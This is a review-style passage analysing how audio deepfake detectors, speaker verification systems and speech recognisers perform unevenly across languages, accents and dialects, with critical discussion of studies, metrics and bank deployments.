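The contrasts show that a detector's success against a synthesiser in one language is a poor guide to its success in another. Borodin and colleagues go a little too far in taking them as direct evidence that language affects detection independently of the synthesiser. They ran each synthesiser with its default settings for each language, including the default voice, so the Danish and Welsh fakes differ in voice and text as well as language. The synthesiser may also have learned one language from better recordings than the other.

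### Higher detection rates in low-resource languages

In Borodin and colleagues' averages, ten of the 11 detectors caught a larger share of fakes in the 45 low-resource languages, which have little recorded speech, than in the corpus as a whole. They nevertheless write that several detectors got noticeably worse on the low-resource languages. The last column below is calculated from the averages for those languages and for the whole corpus.

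| Detector | 45 low-resource languages | Other 21 languages |
|---|---|---|
| aasist3 | 93.3% | 84.2% |
| w2v2_300 | 83.9% | 73.2% |
| tcm_add | 51.3% | 34.4% |
| ssl_aasist | 50.1% | 36.0% |
| nes2net | 38.3% | 25.4% |
| res2tcn | 37.4% | 23.8% |
| rescapsguard | 40.8% | 42.3% |

The differences are much larger for some individual languages. The detector res2tcn caught 0.81% of the English fakes, 95.44% of the Chechen ones and all of the Turkmen ones. The detector sls caught 11.31%, 97.24% and 95.31%, respectively. The English fakes came from four synthesisers and the Chechen and Turkmen fakes from one each, so these figures combine the effects of language and synthesiser.

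The high detection rates may arise because synthesisers for small languages usually have less speech to learn from, which could make their output cruder and easier to spot. They would also arise if the detectors tended to label any unfamiliar language as fake, in which case real Chechen and Turkmen speakers would be flagged too. Results on LRLspoof cannot show which explanation is right, since a program that called every recording fake would get a perfect score.

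The thresholds give some support to the worrying explanation, that high detection rates may mostly reflect a tendency to label recordings as fake. The detector that caught the most fakes, aasist3, had an equal error rate of 41% on the pooled benchmarks. At the threshold used for LRLspoof, it therefore flagged 41% of genuine recordings in those benchmarks, even before the language changed. Seven of the 11 detectors had equal error rates of about 25% or more.

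Unfamiliarity alone cannot explain the results. The detector nes2net detected nearly all the Chechen fakes but none of the Icelandic or Telugu ones. Moksha and Chechen are both minority languages of Russia, and the same synthesiser, Silero, produced the fakes in both, yet res2tcn's detection rates for them differed by 88 percentage points. If detectors treat unfamiliar speech as fake, they do so only for some languages.

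Genuine recordings in these languages would settle the question if they matched the fake speech in speaker, text and recording conditions. Borodin and colleagues point out that recordings from an existing archive would not work, because a detector might distinguish them from the fakes by how the archive's recordings sound. Known false accusations, such as the one against the former Yangon chief minister's video, are not enough, because a single clip cannot show what misled the detector.

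### Genuine speakers flagged as fake

The most detailed figures on how often detectors flag genuine speech as fake, broken down by accent, are from 2024, and the detectors are older. Yadav and colleagues took six detectors trained on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on genuine English recordings from Common Voice. The accent comparison used volunteers in their twenties who labelled their own accent as American, Canadian, British, Australian or South Asian, with 4,900 recordings per accent from women and 8,100 from men. The fakes were the same in every comparison, so any difference came from the genuine recordings.

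Wav2Vec2-AASIST was by far the most accurate of the six detectors on the original benchmark. The table shows the share of genuine recordings it flagged as fake at the threshold from that benchmark, and the equal error rate within each group.

| Accent | Women flagged | Women, equal error rate | Men flagged | Men, equal error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian | 21.5% | 2.3% | 27.4% | 3.6% |
| American | 29.3% | 3.6% | 27.1% | 3.8% |
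| British | 33.9% | 5.5% | 26.8% | 4.0% |
| Australian | 61.5% | 4.7% | 21.8% | 2.5% |
| South Asian | 73.8% | 18.6% | 55.1% | 7.3% |

With a separate threshold for Australian women, their error rate would have been 4.7%, so the detector could distinguish their speech from the fakes. The main problem was that it shifted their scores towards "fake". South Asian women would still have had an error rate of 18.6% with their own threshold, so the detector was also worse at separating their speech from the fakes.

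A more lenient threshold, at which the detector missed 8% of the benchmark fakes, reduced false positives for everyone but widened the relative gap. At this threshold, the detector wrongly flagged 0.9% of the Canadian women's recordings and 27.5% of the South Asian women's, about 30 times the rate.

It is less certain that accent caused these differences. Australian women fared second worst among the women, while Australian men fared best among the men, which is odd if the detector was reacting to an Australian accent. Common Voice lets one volunteer record many sentences, so a few people with unusual microphones could dominate a group. Yadav and colleagues drew each sample five times and took the small variation between draws as a sign that demographics, rather than the content of the recordings, explained the results. But every draw came from the same pool of volunteers, so the small variation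 cannot show whether other Australian women would get similar scores.

Most of the remaining detectors were too inaccurate for a useful comparison between accents. LFCC-GMM flagged essentially every genuine recording from every group as fake, and TSSDNet flagged 95% to 99% of the women's recordings in each accent. Their gaps between accents were small only because they performed badly for everyone. PS3DT's rates varied more: it flagged 42.6% of the recordings by Canadian women and 79.5% of those by Australian women, but among men its highest rate was for British speakers.

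In *Detecting Spoof Voices in Asian Non-Native Speech*, Adila, Mawalim and Unoki (2024) studied speakers of English as a second language. They trained simple classifiers on native English speech, using hand-designed acoustic measurements instead of a pretrained encoder. The classifier that did best on native speech had an equal error rate of 6.9% on that speech and 41.5% on English spoken by Indonesians and Thais, which is not far from guessing.

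The two test sets differed in more than accent. The native recordings came from volunteer audiobooks, and the non-native ones from 21 Indonesian and Thai speakers reading news articles in a soundproof room. The native fakes came from eight synthesis methods, and the non-native ones from three others. When Adila and colleagues added non-native speech to the training data, the error rate on non-native speech fell to 12.7%. But the added speech came from the same room and the same three synthesis methods as the non-native test set, so the improvement is weak evidence about accent itself. FairSSD provides better evidence because its genuine recordings all come from one collection and it uses the same fakes in every comparison.

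### Genuine and fake speech in several languages

*SCDF* (Staněk, Srna and colleagues, 2025) tests five deepfake detectors on real and synthetic speech in the voices of 50 European Parliament speakers, five men and five women in each of Czech, English, French, German and Spanish. The test set has 1,250 genuine recordings and 236,000 fakes made with four synthesisers. All five detectors use an XLS-R encoder, but they have different classifier heads and were trained on either the 2019 or the latest edition of ASVspoof.

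| Classifier head and training set | Czech | German | English | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST, ASVspoof 2019 | 5.3% | 10.0% | 7.2% | 6.4% | 7.1% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 2019 | 10.4% | 15.1% | 13.2% | 11.0% | 15.2% |
| AASIST, ASVspoof 5 | 13.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% | 14.1% | 13.5% |
| MHFA, ASVspoof 5 | 13.0% | 12.8% | 11.5% | 8.0% | 8.6% |
| SLS, ASVspoof 5 | 12.4% | 18.4% | 15.0% | 12.8% | 12.6% |

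The equal error rate was highest for German with three detectors, for French with one and for Czech with another. English had the lowest rate only once, although all five detectors were trained on English. With every detector, scores differed significantly between languages for fakes but not for genuine speech. The result for genuine speech does not establish that the detectors treat speakers of all five languages equally, because each language has only 250 genuine recordings, from ten people, compared with 47,200 fakes. Even a trivial difference can be statistically significant with that many fakes, but only a large one would be detected with so few genuine recordings.

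Error rates varied more by synthesiser than by language. The AASIST detector, trained on ASVspoof 5, had equal error rates ranging from 11.0% to 18.5% across languages and from 5.4% to 29.4% across synthesisers.

SpeechFake trained two detectors on English and Chinese and tested them on 46 languages. The genuine test speech came from Common Voice, and the fakes came from six synthesisers that also appear in the training data. One detector was AASIST, a small network that learns only from the training set, and the other combined AASIST with XLS-R. The table shows equal error rates after 50 passes through the training data.

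| Test language | AASIST alone | XLS-R with AASIST |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60% | 0.15% |
| Chinese | 3.48% | 0.29% |
| Korean | 3.46% | 0.03% |
| French | 9.70% | 0.42% |
| Hindi | 20.25% | 0.98% |
| 37 less common languages, pooled | 4.93% | 0.23% |

The detector did much worse in Hindi than in English without a pretrained encoder. Adding one almost closed the gap, but only with longer training. After 20 passes, the XLS-R detector still had an error rate of 11.9% in Hindi and 12.1% in French, though this was about half the rate of AASIST alone at the same stage, so the multilingual pretraining was already helping. The final error rates are probably too low, because XLS-R's pretraining data included Common Voice and the encoder may already have processed some of the genuine test recordings. All the synthesisers were also familiar to the detector, so the results are weak evidence of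 how it would handle a new synthesiser in Hindi.

In *Towards Quantifying and Reducing Language Mismatch Effects in Cross-Lingual Speech Anti-Spoofing*, Liu, Kukanov and colleagues (2024) trained seven detectors on ASVspoof 2019 and tested them on WaveFake, a collection of English and Japanese speech. Adding the Japanese speech to the English test raised the equal error rate by an average of 20.1% in relative terms, with the average rate rising from about 36.6% to 43.8%. Guessing would give 50%, so the detectors already performed poorly on English alone.

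Part of that increase may come from how the second test was scored rather than from worse detection in Japanese. The test pooled the two languages under one threshold, so a uniform shift in the Japanese scores could have raised the error rate by itself. The synthesis methods were also similar but not identical, which may have contributed.

### Why the studies disagree

*BabelFake* (2026), by Segna, Tschesche and Rohrbach, reports that no language was consistently harder for detectors than the others. The researchers recruited 496 people from 45 countries to record themselves on webcams in English, French, German, Italian or Spanish, and made about 380,000 fake clips from the footage. They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a detector scores a random fake higher than a random genuine clip, which is 50% for guessing.

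The same type of detector did best on different languages depending on its training data. When Segna and colleagues trained the audio-visual version of the (B)RAVEn detector on the DeepSpeak dataset, it did best on English, with an AUC of 78.7%, and worst on French, with 70.4%. When they trained it on the multilingual MAVOS-DD dataset, it did best on Italian, with 77.4%, and scored 73.1% on English.

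These results apply mainly to video. The two audio-only versions of the detector had an average AUC of 52%, close to guessing. Many of the fakes have an altered face but the original soundtrack, so an audio detector had nothing to find. When the voice was also cloned, the better of the two reached an AUC between 64.5% and 69.5%, depending on the video manipulation method. BabelFake is therefore weak evidence about speech detectors, though its main finding agrees with SCDF's.

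The contrast with LRLspoof's gaps of 60 to 99 points has several causes, and an important one is how the studies measure error. SCDF, SpeechFake and BabelFake report equal error rates or AUC within each language, which don't change when all of a language's scores shift by the same amount. LRLspoof and FairSSD apply a threshold set on other data, so the same shift changes their error rates. A study that reported only equal error rates would show almost no problem for the Australian women in FairSSD.

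SCDF and BabelFake cover only large European languages, but work on language orthogonalization found that errors grow with the distance between the training and test languages, so a detector could treat German and Spanish similarly and still do badly in Hindi. LRLspoof includes many more distant languages, but its contrasts are selected extreme cases.

Training data can affect error rates for reasons that have little to do with language. Liu and colleagues trained a detector on public English collections and tested it on fakes in ten languages, including Russian, Tamil and Hausa. Its equal error rates on the two test sets were 33.5% and 21.1%. When they added about 480,000 recordings from private collections to the training data, the rates fell to 5.7% and 1.2%. The added data was 99.93% English. They do not describe it further, so it may have contained synthesis methods or recording conditions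 like those in the tests. Still, a lack of other languages in training cannot have been the main reason for the original errors.

An XLS-R detector trained only on SpeechFake's Chinese data had an equal error rate of 0.99% on the English ASVspoof 2019 test, compared with 5.28% for one trained only on SpeechFake's English data. The Chinese and English parts used partly different synthesisers, and those in the Chinese part may have prepared the detector better for the test.

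The studies do not support a general ranking of languages from easy to hard. The gap for a given language depends on the detector, its training data and the synthesiser that made the fakes. A bank or newsroom uses one detector with one threshold, and that combination can have a very large gap for the people it screens, even if the average gap across detectors is small.

### Accent as evidence of a fake

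A detector can also use accent legitimately. In *Synthetic speech detection in Brazilian Portuguese through accent-related features*, Leite, Valadares and Biscainho (2026) argue that synthesisers trained on speakers from all over Brazil blend their accents into one that nobody has. For example, Brazilians pronounce an "s" at the end of a syllable as "s" in some regions and as "sh" in others. A synthetic voice may switch between the two, whereas individual speakers are fairly consistent.

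One study measured how 364 real speakers and 57 synthetic voices from eight providers pronounced sounds that vary between regions. Each classifier was tested on providers it had not trained on. One that used only 46 numbers describing consonants did surprisingly well, with an equal error rate of 3.3%. XLS-R embeddings gave 1.8%, and the two together gave 1.5%. These differences are small compared with the variation between test rounds, which was 3 to 5 points, so the benefit of adding consonant measurements to XLS-R is unproven.

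The method needs many recordings of the same speaker. Leite and colleagues found that accuracy improved steadily only once they had more than about ten, so it would be little use for a single voice message. It might also be unfair to people with mixed accents, such as someone who grew up in Rio de Janeiro and moved south, or a foreigner who learned Portuguese from teachers in several regions. Their pronunciation may vary for the same reason that a synthesiser's does. Anyone who wants to use this cue should first measure its false positive rate on such speakers.

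### Missing accent labels

Few studies measure errors by accent because few collections of deepfake speech record the speakers' accents. Staněk and colleagues note that the main ASVspoof datasets often give only a speaker number and the synthesis settings. To build their SCDF dataset, they had to look up speakers' ages by hand in public sources. They suggest adding whether each person is speaking their native language, but SCDF does not yet include this.

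Existing accent labels are crude. Yadav and colleagues began with about 1.78 million validated English recordings in Common Voice, but only about 0.9 million had the age, gender and accent labels they needed. The collection has more than 100 accent labels, many with fewer than 100 recordings, so the researchers kept the five most common. The "South Asian" label covers speakers with dozens of first languages, so the 73.8% false positive rate for women in that group could conceal large differences between them. Leite and colleagues say that Brazilian Portuguese has no large collection with accent labels.

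BabelFake's English speakers come from Britain, the United States, Canada, South Africa and elsewhere, but the study reports results by language, sex and ethnicity, not by accent. Dialect gets even less attention. FairSSD uses recordings from Common Voice, whose volunteers mostly read supplied sentences, so it can show how a detector reacts to someone's pronunciation but not to the words and grammar they would use at home.

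## Speaker verification: same-language strangers and accented customers

A voice login accepts a caller if the similarity between the call's embedding and the one stored at enrolment, usually measured as cosine similarity, is above a threshold. Letting a stranger in is called a false accept, and turning the customer away is called a false reject.

The encoder is usually a network trained to tell thousands of speakers apart, such as ECAPA-TDNN. Most people in its training data speak only one language, so two recordings in different languages nearly always come from different people. The network can therefore lower its training error by keeping some information about language, even though switching languages doesn't change who is speaking.

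### A worked example

Suppose every embedding has length 1 and consists of three parts at right angles. The speaker accounts for 60% of its squared length, the language for 10%, and things that change with every recording, such as the words and background noise, for 30%. The average similarity of two recordings is then the sum of the shares they have in common. Suppose also that scores vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 0.1, and that a bank sets its threshold at 0.35.

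| Caller | In common with the enrolled recording | Average score | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, same language | Speaker and language | 0.7 | 0.02% rejected |
| Customer, different language | Speaker | 0.6 | 0.62% rejected |
| Stranger, same language | Language | 0.1 | 0.62% accepted |
| Stranger, different language | Nothing | 0.0 | 0.02% accepted |

A stranger who speaks the customer's language is about 27 times as likely to be accepted as one who does not, and customers who switch language are 27 times as likely to be rejected as those who do not. The bank can raise the acceptance threshold to keep out more strangers, but it will then reject more customers who switch.

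Real systems behave much like this. The 2026 TidyVoice contest used Common Voice volunteers who had recorded in more than one language. *TidyVoice 2026 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (Farhadipour, Marquenie and colleagues, 2026) reports the equal error rates of the organisers' own system on 808 speakers and 40 languages.

| Customer's two recordings | Customer and stranger | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
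| Same language | Different languages | 0.88% |
| Different languages | Different languages | 1.79% |
| Same language | Same language | 2.97% |
| Different languages | Same language | 5.19% |

The worked example predicts the easiest and hardest cases correctly, but it gives the two middle rows the same error rate. In the contest, a stranger who shared the customer's language raised the error rate more than a customer who switched languages. Some of the increase in errors from switching may also come from a change of microphone, since volunteers could have recorded their two languages at different times.

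The difference was clearer in languages missing from the training data. *Simple Language Normalization Wins* (Hosseini-Kivanani, 2026) describes an entry that removes the directions in which one person's embeddings differ between languages. When both recordings were in unseen languages, its equal error rate was 8.4% to 9.2% against strangers who spoke another language and 12.9% to 13.3% against strangers who spoke the same one. The rate differed by less than one percentage point depending on whether the customer had switched languages.

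The usual benchmarks can miss this problem. Most of them come from VoxCeleb, a collection of YouTube clips of public figures speaking mainly English. According to *Disentangled representation learning for multilingual speaker recognition* (2022), the original VoxCeleb1 tests probably include very few cases of one person speaking two languages. The paper introduces a test with 404,287 pairs of clips in which one person speaks two different languages, and as many pairs in which two strangers speak the same language.

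### The same people in two languages

Most comparisons between languages also compare different people. Buitrago and Hernando (2026), in *Disentangling Speaker and Language Effects in Cross-Lingual Speaker Verification for Iberian Languages*, avoided this by using Common Voice volunteers who had recorded in Spanish and also in Catalan (300 people), Basque (64), Portuguese (40) or Galician (21). They trained a multilingual HuBERT encoder to recognise speakers, computed a centroid for each person in each language, and measured the distance between each person's centroids.

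The average shift was 0.79 between Spanish and Portuguese, 0.43 between Spanish and Galician, and a little over 0.5 for the other two pairs. Buitrago and Hernando also measured whether speakers shifted in the same direction. The average cosine similarity between their shifts was 0.42 for Portuguese and 0.03 for Galician. A shared direction makes two strangers look alike, so Portuguese fits the worked example and Galician does not. The size of the shifts is harder to interpret, because two sets of recordings by one person in one language would also have slightly different centroids.

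They also compared how much verification in one language improves with extra training speech in that language and with the same amount in another language. If the system ignored language, both would help equally. The departure from equality was 28% to 40% smaller for the three pairs of Romance languages when the same bilingual people were tested in both languages, instead of different people. For Basque it was slightly larger. Differences between speakers therefore explain part of the apparent language effect, but most of it remains.

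### How similar two strangers sound

In the closest study of strangers' scores, *On the influence of language similarity in non-target speaker verification trials*, Reuter and Jessen (2025) compared only recordings of different people. They tested whether strangers get higher scores when they speak the same language, and whether strangers who speak different languages get higher scores when those languages are similar, as judged by a separate language identification network.

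They tested two versions of ECAPA-TDNN, one trained on all of VoxCeleb, which includes some German and French, and one trained only on English recordings. The test speech came from GlobalPhone, a collection of read sentences, and from a set of telephone conversations. They cut the read speech to five seconds and the telephone speech to 20. GlobalPhone has no English, so they added English speakers from LibriSpeech audiobooks.

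The first hypothesis held throughout. The table shows average scores for pairs of different women in the read speech, from the version trained on all of VoxCeleb.

| Language of the first woman | Second woman speaks the same language | Highest average with another language | Second woman speaks English |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.121 | 0.087 (Mandarin, Thai) | – |
| French | 0.243 | 0.102 (Korean) | 0.086 |
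| Spanish | 0.274 | 0.184 (Thai) | 0.086 |
| Russian | 0.293 | 0.245 (Croatian) | 0.077 |
| Mandarin | 0.392 | 0.298 (Korean) | 0.087 |
| Thai | 0.398 | 0.274 (Mandarin) | 0.087 |

Two Thai women who have never met get a similarity score more than three times as high as two English-speaking women who have never met. If the scores in each language are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, close to what Reuter and Jessen measured between languages, a threshold of 0.43 would admit 0.1% of English-speaking strangers, 8.5% of Russian-speaking ones and 37% of Thai-speaking ones. These percentages are rough extrapolations, because real scores may not follow a normal distribution at the extremes and the speech samples last only five seconds. The study also has no scores for genuine customers, so its data are not enough to calculate error rates.

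The second hypothesis held only for languages that were rare or absent in training. Russian women scored higher with Croatian, Czech and Bulgarian women than with English or Thai women. For English, French and German speakers, the other speaker's language made little difference. Reuter and Jessen think the network learned to separate speakers of its main training languages from everyone else, but not to separate speakers of the remaining languages from each other. Language relatedness does not fully explain the scores, since Spanish women scored higher with Thai women (0.184) than with Portuguese women (0.145).

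Training on more languages made scores correlate more strongly with language similarity. For Russian read speech, the correlation was 0.36 with the multilingual version and 0.19 with the English-only version. For telephone speech, it was 0.55 and 0.40, respectively. The English-only network may have learned less about other languages.

These shifts matter in court because examiners judge a score by comparing it with scores between known strangers. If they have no recordings in the suspect's language and use another language instead, a score typical of two strangers can look unusually high, which counts against the suspect.

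### Accents within one language

Accent has a similar effect when everyone speaks English. Wang, Wang and Gales (2019), in *Non-native Speaker Verification for Spoken Language Assessment*, looked for people taking a Cambridge business English test on someone else's behalf. They drew 200 candidates from each of six first languages and recorded which strangers the system mistook for a candidate. If accent made no difference, about one in six of these strangers would share the candidate's first language. The actual share was 45% for Spanish speakers, 75% for Arabic speakers and 93% for Thai speakers.

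The Thai figure partly reflects proficiency. Most Thai candidates were beginners, whose short answers make speakers harder to tell apart, and they also caused 13% to 34% of the false accepts in the other groups. When every impostor shared the candidate's first language, the equal error rate rose from 0.49% to 0.71%, and on a second exam from 0.55% to 0.98%. These rates are low because the system had about three minutes of speech from enrolment and another minute to check, far more than a bank usually gets. Someone paying an impostor would probably choose one with the same first language, so the higher rates are the relevant ones.

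Estevez and Ferrer (2022), in *Study on the Fairness of Speaker Verification Systems on Underrepresented Accents*, compared English speech by men from nine countries, with 17 to 19 men per country. With the same threshold for every accent, one system accepted 8.63% of strangers when both men had Indian accents, about ten times the rate for American accents. Pairs of Indian strangers received higher scores, but the system's ability to separate customers from strangers varied much less between accents. The researchers reduced the gap by balancing nationalities in part of the training.

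In *OpenSVBench*, Shangguan, Xu and Wang (2026) ran 18 public systems on 26 test sets, sorted into 11 groups by type of difficulty. The average equal error rate on accents and dialects was 24.76%, the second highest after 27.36% for recordings of different genres. Even the strongest systems had rates of about 20% to 22% on accents and dialects. By contrast, a system with the same kind of encoder as the overall winner has reached 0.14% on the easiest VoxCeleb test.

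The 24.76% does not measure how much accent adds to the error rate, because the benchmark has no matching test with mainstream accents. It averages results on a set of English accents and a set of Chinese dialects, whose recording methods also differ. A system trained on the collection that supplied the Chinese set had an equal error rate of 12.0% on that set and 28.9% on the English accents. Shangguan and colleagues warn that their groups do not isolate causes. Cross-language comparisons were not among the six hardest groups, although the TidyVoice results show that language matters.

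*InterBias-SV* (Kamel, Dutta and colleagues, 2026) tested English with six L2 accents and averaged the equal error rates of 12 encoders. The averages ranged from 15.9% for Arabic speakers to 18.2% for Hindi speakers, compared with 11.0% for speakers labelled native. The L2 recordings came from L2-ARCTIC and the native ones from the English part of Common Voice, so the gap may reflect different recordings as well as accents. Common Voice also does not guarantee that its English speakers are native. In tests that combined L2 and native speakers, the rate was only 8.4%, possibly because differences in accent or recording quality made strangers easier to reject.

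The absolute error rates are a poor guide to what a bank would see, because five of the 12 encoders were general-purpose models, such as WavLM, not trained to recognise speakers. Their equal error rates averaged between 33% and 42% over the whole benchmark, and most of the other seven were near 10%.

An accent does not always make a person harder to recognise. *FROST-EMA* (2025) compared how well Finnish and Russian speakers were recognised in their first and second languages. The equal error rate for women fell from 5.17% in their first language to 3.33% in their second, while for men it rose from 3.33% to 4.27%. Imitating a foreign accent raised the equal error rate slightly for both sexes. The dataset is small, and these differences could be due to chance.

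### How the choice of metric changes the verdict

Researchers testing the same kind of system on the same data have disagreed about which groups it favours. Hutiri, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *As Biased as You Measure*, traced much of the disagreement to how studies measure bias. They tested one system on VoxCeleb speakers, grouped by nationality and gender. Indian men had an equal error rate of 3.2%, below the average of 3.7%. But at a single threshold that accepted 0.1% of strangers overall, the rate for Indian men was 0.5%.

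Both figures can be right, because an equal error rate does not reflect a shift in a group's scores. To show who bears the risk, a study should report each group's false accepts and false rejects at the shared threshold. Possible remedies are setting a threshold for each group or adjusting each score by comparing it with scores from other speakers.

A second choice is whether to subtract error rates or divide them. The fairness discrepancy rate, a common summary, subtracts:

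FDR = 1 − [α × ΔFAR + (1 − α) × ΔFRR]

ΔFAR is the gap between the highest and lowest false accept rates among the groups, and ΔFRR is the same gap for false rejects. The weight α sets how much false accepts count. A score of 1 means no bias.

Suppose one system accepts 0.1% of strangers in group A and 0.5% in group B, while another accepts 5.0% and 5.4%. If only false accepts count, both systems score 0.996. But customers in group B face five times the risk of those in group A in the first system, and only 1.08 times the risk in the second. The formula gives any system with low false accept rates a score close to 1, even if one group's rate is several times another's.

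Hutiri and colleagues found this contradiction in their own results. At the threshold with 0.1% false accepts, the fairness discrepancy rate was about 0.99, which is nearly perfect. A ratio-based measure, which averages the absolute logarithm of each group's rate divided by the overall rate, was about 0.65. At that value, a typical group's rate is about twice or half the overall rate.

They illustrate the risk with an attacker who tries a stolen device once a minute. At a false accept rate of 0.1%, the attacker would probably succeed within 17 hours, and at 0.5%, the rate for Indian men, within about three and a half. The calculation treats attempts as independent, but in practice an attacker's voice either resembles the owner's or does not, and many services would lock the account after a few failures. The risk per attempt is still five times higher at the second rate, however many attempts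 the attacker makes.

Researchers still use the difference-based measure despite this criticism. *VoxTubeS* (2026) applies it to ten accents with a weight of 0.95 on false accepts. It does so at the threshold where the two kinds of error are equal, which makes the false accept rates larger and the problem less severe.

Ratios become meaningless when the denominator is close to zero. Kamel and colleagues divided the gap between men's and women's error rates in noise by the gap in clean speech. For one encoder the clean gap was 0.04 percentage points, and the ratio ranged from −158 to +194 depending on the noise. Hutiri and colleagues recommend a ratio of two error rates, which is more stable than a ratio of two gaps, but a group with no observed false accepts still has no usable ratio. The simplest protection is to publish each group's error rates and number of speakers alongside any summary.

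The number of speakers matters more than the number of comparisons. Estevez and Ferrer had over 30,000 comparisons between strangers for each country, but 18 men form only 153 different pairs, so two men who sound alike could produce a large share of a country's false accepts. The results of Hutiri and colleagues also look partly like chance, since a German accent can hardly explain why German women had the highest equal error rate of the groups they list, 10.6%, while German men had one of the lowest, 3.0%.

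### Evidence from banks

Banks use speaker verification to protect accounts, and pensioners in Mexico use it to prove by phone that they are still alive. Public evidence about errors in these services is mostly anecdotal. Biometric Update's *BBC reporter and his twin dupe HSBC voice ID recognition system* describes how a BBC reporter's non-identical twin got into the reporter's account in 2017 by imitating his voice. HSBC said that twins have similar voiceprints and promised to review the system's sensitivity. The case is weak evidence about strangers because twins usually share genes and a childhood home as well as an accent.

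Vendors report average accuracy, such as the figure of over 96% after three seconds of speech that Phonexia advertises on *ROI Increase*, a page aimed at banks. The figure was measured on a real bank's calls. Phonexia also says that a voice's unique properties stay the same in any language or accent. An average cannot support that claim, since a bank whose callers mostly share one accent could reach 96% even if the system failed for many callers with other accents. In *OpenSVBench*, the 18 systems' average equal error rate on three-second clips was 4.7% for VoxCeleb's mostly English speech and 15.6% for a Chinese collection. A bank could check its own service by counting false rejects among callers who later proved their identity another way, and by testing strangers with the same first language against each other.

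## Speech recognition across accents and dialects

A speech recogniser is a classifier that produces text by making many small decisions in a row, rather than giving a single label. A wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for transcription chooses a letter, or a "blank" meaning no new letter, for each of the 50 frames in a second of speech. A rule then merges repeated letters and drops the blanks. Whisper produces the transcript one word or part of a word at a time, choosing each based on the audio and the text so far. An accent that moves one vowel close to another can cause errors in any of these choices.

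Transcription errors also carry over into any program that uses the text, such as a voice assistant, software that drafts clinical notes, or a toxicity filter that judges speech by its transcript.

### From the 2020 audit to recent systems

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of Black and white Americans. *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) reports that the word error rate (WER) was roughly twice as high for speakers of African American English across more than 2,000 matched recordings. The gap was as large when the two groups said identical phrases. Koenecke and colleagues therefore attributed it mainly to the acoustic models, which match audio to speech sounds, and less to the language models, which estimate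 what words are likely to come next.

Recognisers have grown enormously since then. Whisper's developers, for example, trained it on 680,000 hours of speech. To find out whether the gaps had shrunk, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 systems released between October 2021 and November 2025 on eight sets of English recordings that none of the systems' developers had used for testing. In each set, they compared a standard accent, mainstream American or southern British, with the accent that had the highest average WER.

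Averaged over the 16 systems, the gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. Some of the latest systems still had gaps of about 10 points on read sentences and 20 points on unscripted speech. Even a 9-point gap is noticeable in use. If a recogniser gets 2% of words wrong for one speaker and 11% for another, and the errors are independent, it will transcribe a ten-word sentence perfectly 82% of the time for the first speaker and 31% for the second.

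These figures overstate the gap for a typical accent, because Metzger and colleagues chose the worst accent in each set. The figures still show how badly a recogniser can perform for a particular group.

The gap narrowed significantly over the four years in only two of the eight sets. In one of these, a collection of accents from the British Isles, the gap widened again among the most recent systems, and the newest system's gap was 9.2 points, equal to the average for the whole period. The other six sets are weaker evidence of a lack of progress. With 16 systems, a rank correlation between release date and gap must reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so the test could miss a moderate improvement. The audit does not cover systems released in 2026.

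Metzger and colleagues found that newer systems were sometimes much worse than older ones, especially for minority accents. On one set of sentences, Meta's MMS had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier Whisper model for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. When a later system did worse than an earlier one on that set, its WER was higher by an average of 14.1 points for Nkore speakers and 2.7 points for mainstream Americans. Some of this difference may arise because error rates that start out higher also tend to change by more points.

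A likely reason is that developers rarely test across accents. Only 12 of the 61 English evaluations in these systems' technical reports use a test set designed to include a variety of accents. MMS's developers mainly wanted to cover more languages. They used English tests to check that quality had not dropped too far, and those tests could not have revealed a collapse on Ugandan accents.

Whether a gap has shrunk can also depend on whether researchers measure it in percentage points or as a ratio. If WER falls from 10% to 3% for one group and from 20% to 9% for another, the gap narrows from 10 points to 6, but the second group's error rate goes from twice the first's to three times. Mojarad and Tang cite a 2025 study by Roll and Graham in which the relative gap for L2 speakers widened as recognisers became larger and more accurate.

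### Spanish captions, Indian clinics and phoneme recognisers

YouTube offers a single setting for automatic captions in Spanish, a language with 21 national standards. Jimenez and Kern (2026), in *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System*, uploaded recordings of 278 speakers from seven countries and compared the captions with human transcripts. The word error rate was 16% for Puerto Rico, 18% for Mexico, 20% for Peru, 22% for Chile, Colombia and Venezuela, and 24% for Argentina. A comparable 2017 study of YouTube's English captions found a difference of about 25 points between Scottish and Californian speakers.

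Dialect probably does not explain the eight-point range in Spanish. The Puerto Rican figure comes from five women. The Mexican recordings are TEDx talks, whereas most of the others are scripted sentences. The published figures for Mexico are also inconsistent, because the overall rate of 18% is lower than the rates for both women (19%) and men (20%). Most importantly, when Jimenez and Kern added the loudness of the recordings to their statistical model, none of the differences between countries remained significant. Some communities may speak more loudly than others, but some volunteers may also have sat closer to the microphone or set it differently.

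The gaps between languages are much larger. *ASR Under the Stethoscope* (Kumar, Shivaprakash and colleagues, 2025) tested eight recognisers on 162 psychiatric interviews in Indian English, Hindi and Kannada, a language of southern India. Hospital staff had recorded the interviews on phones, often in busy wards. The table shows the WER for six of the systems.

| System | Indian English | Hindi | Kannada |
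|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14% | 19% | 35% |
| Sarvam Saarika 2.5 | 34% | 39% | 54% |
| Gemma 3n | 40% | 48% | 91% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 47% | 72% | 99% |
| Omnilingual ASR | 59% | 44% | 77% |
| Google Speech-to-Text | 75% | 86% | 95% |

Every system did worst on Kannada. This is partly because Kannada speakers attach long strings of suffixes to a word, and the measure counts the whole word as an error if a single suffix is wrong. But Whisper also left out 77% of the words in the median Kannada recording. The choice of system mattered even more than the language, since Gemini had a lower error rate on Kannada than Whisper had on English.

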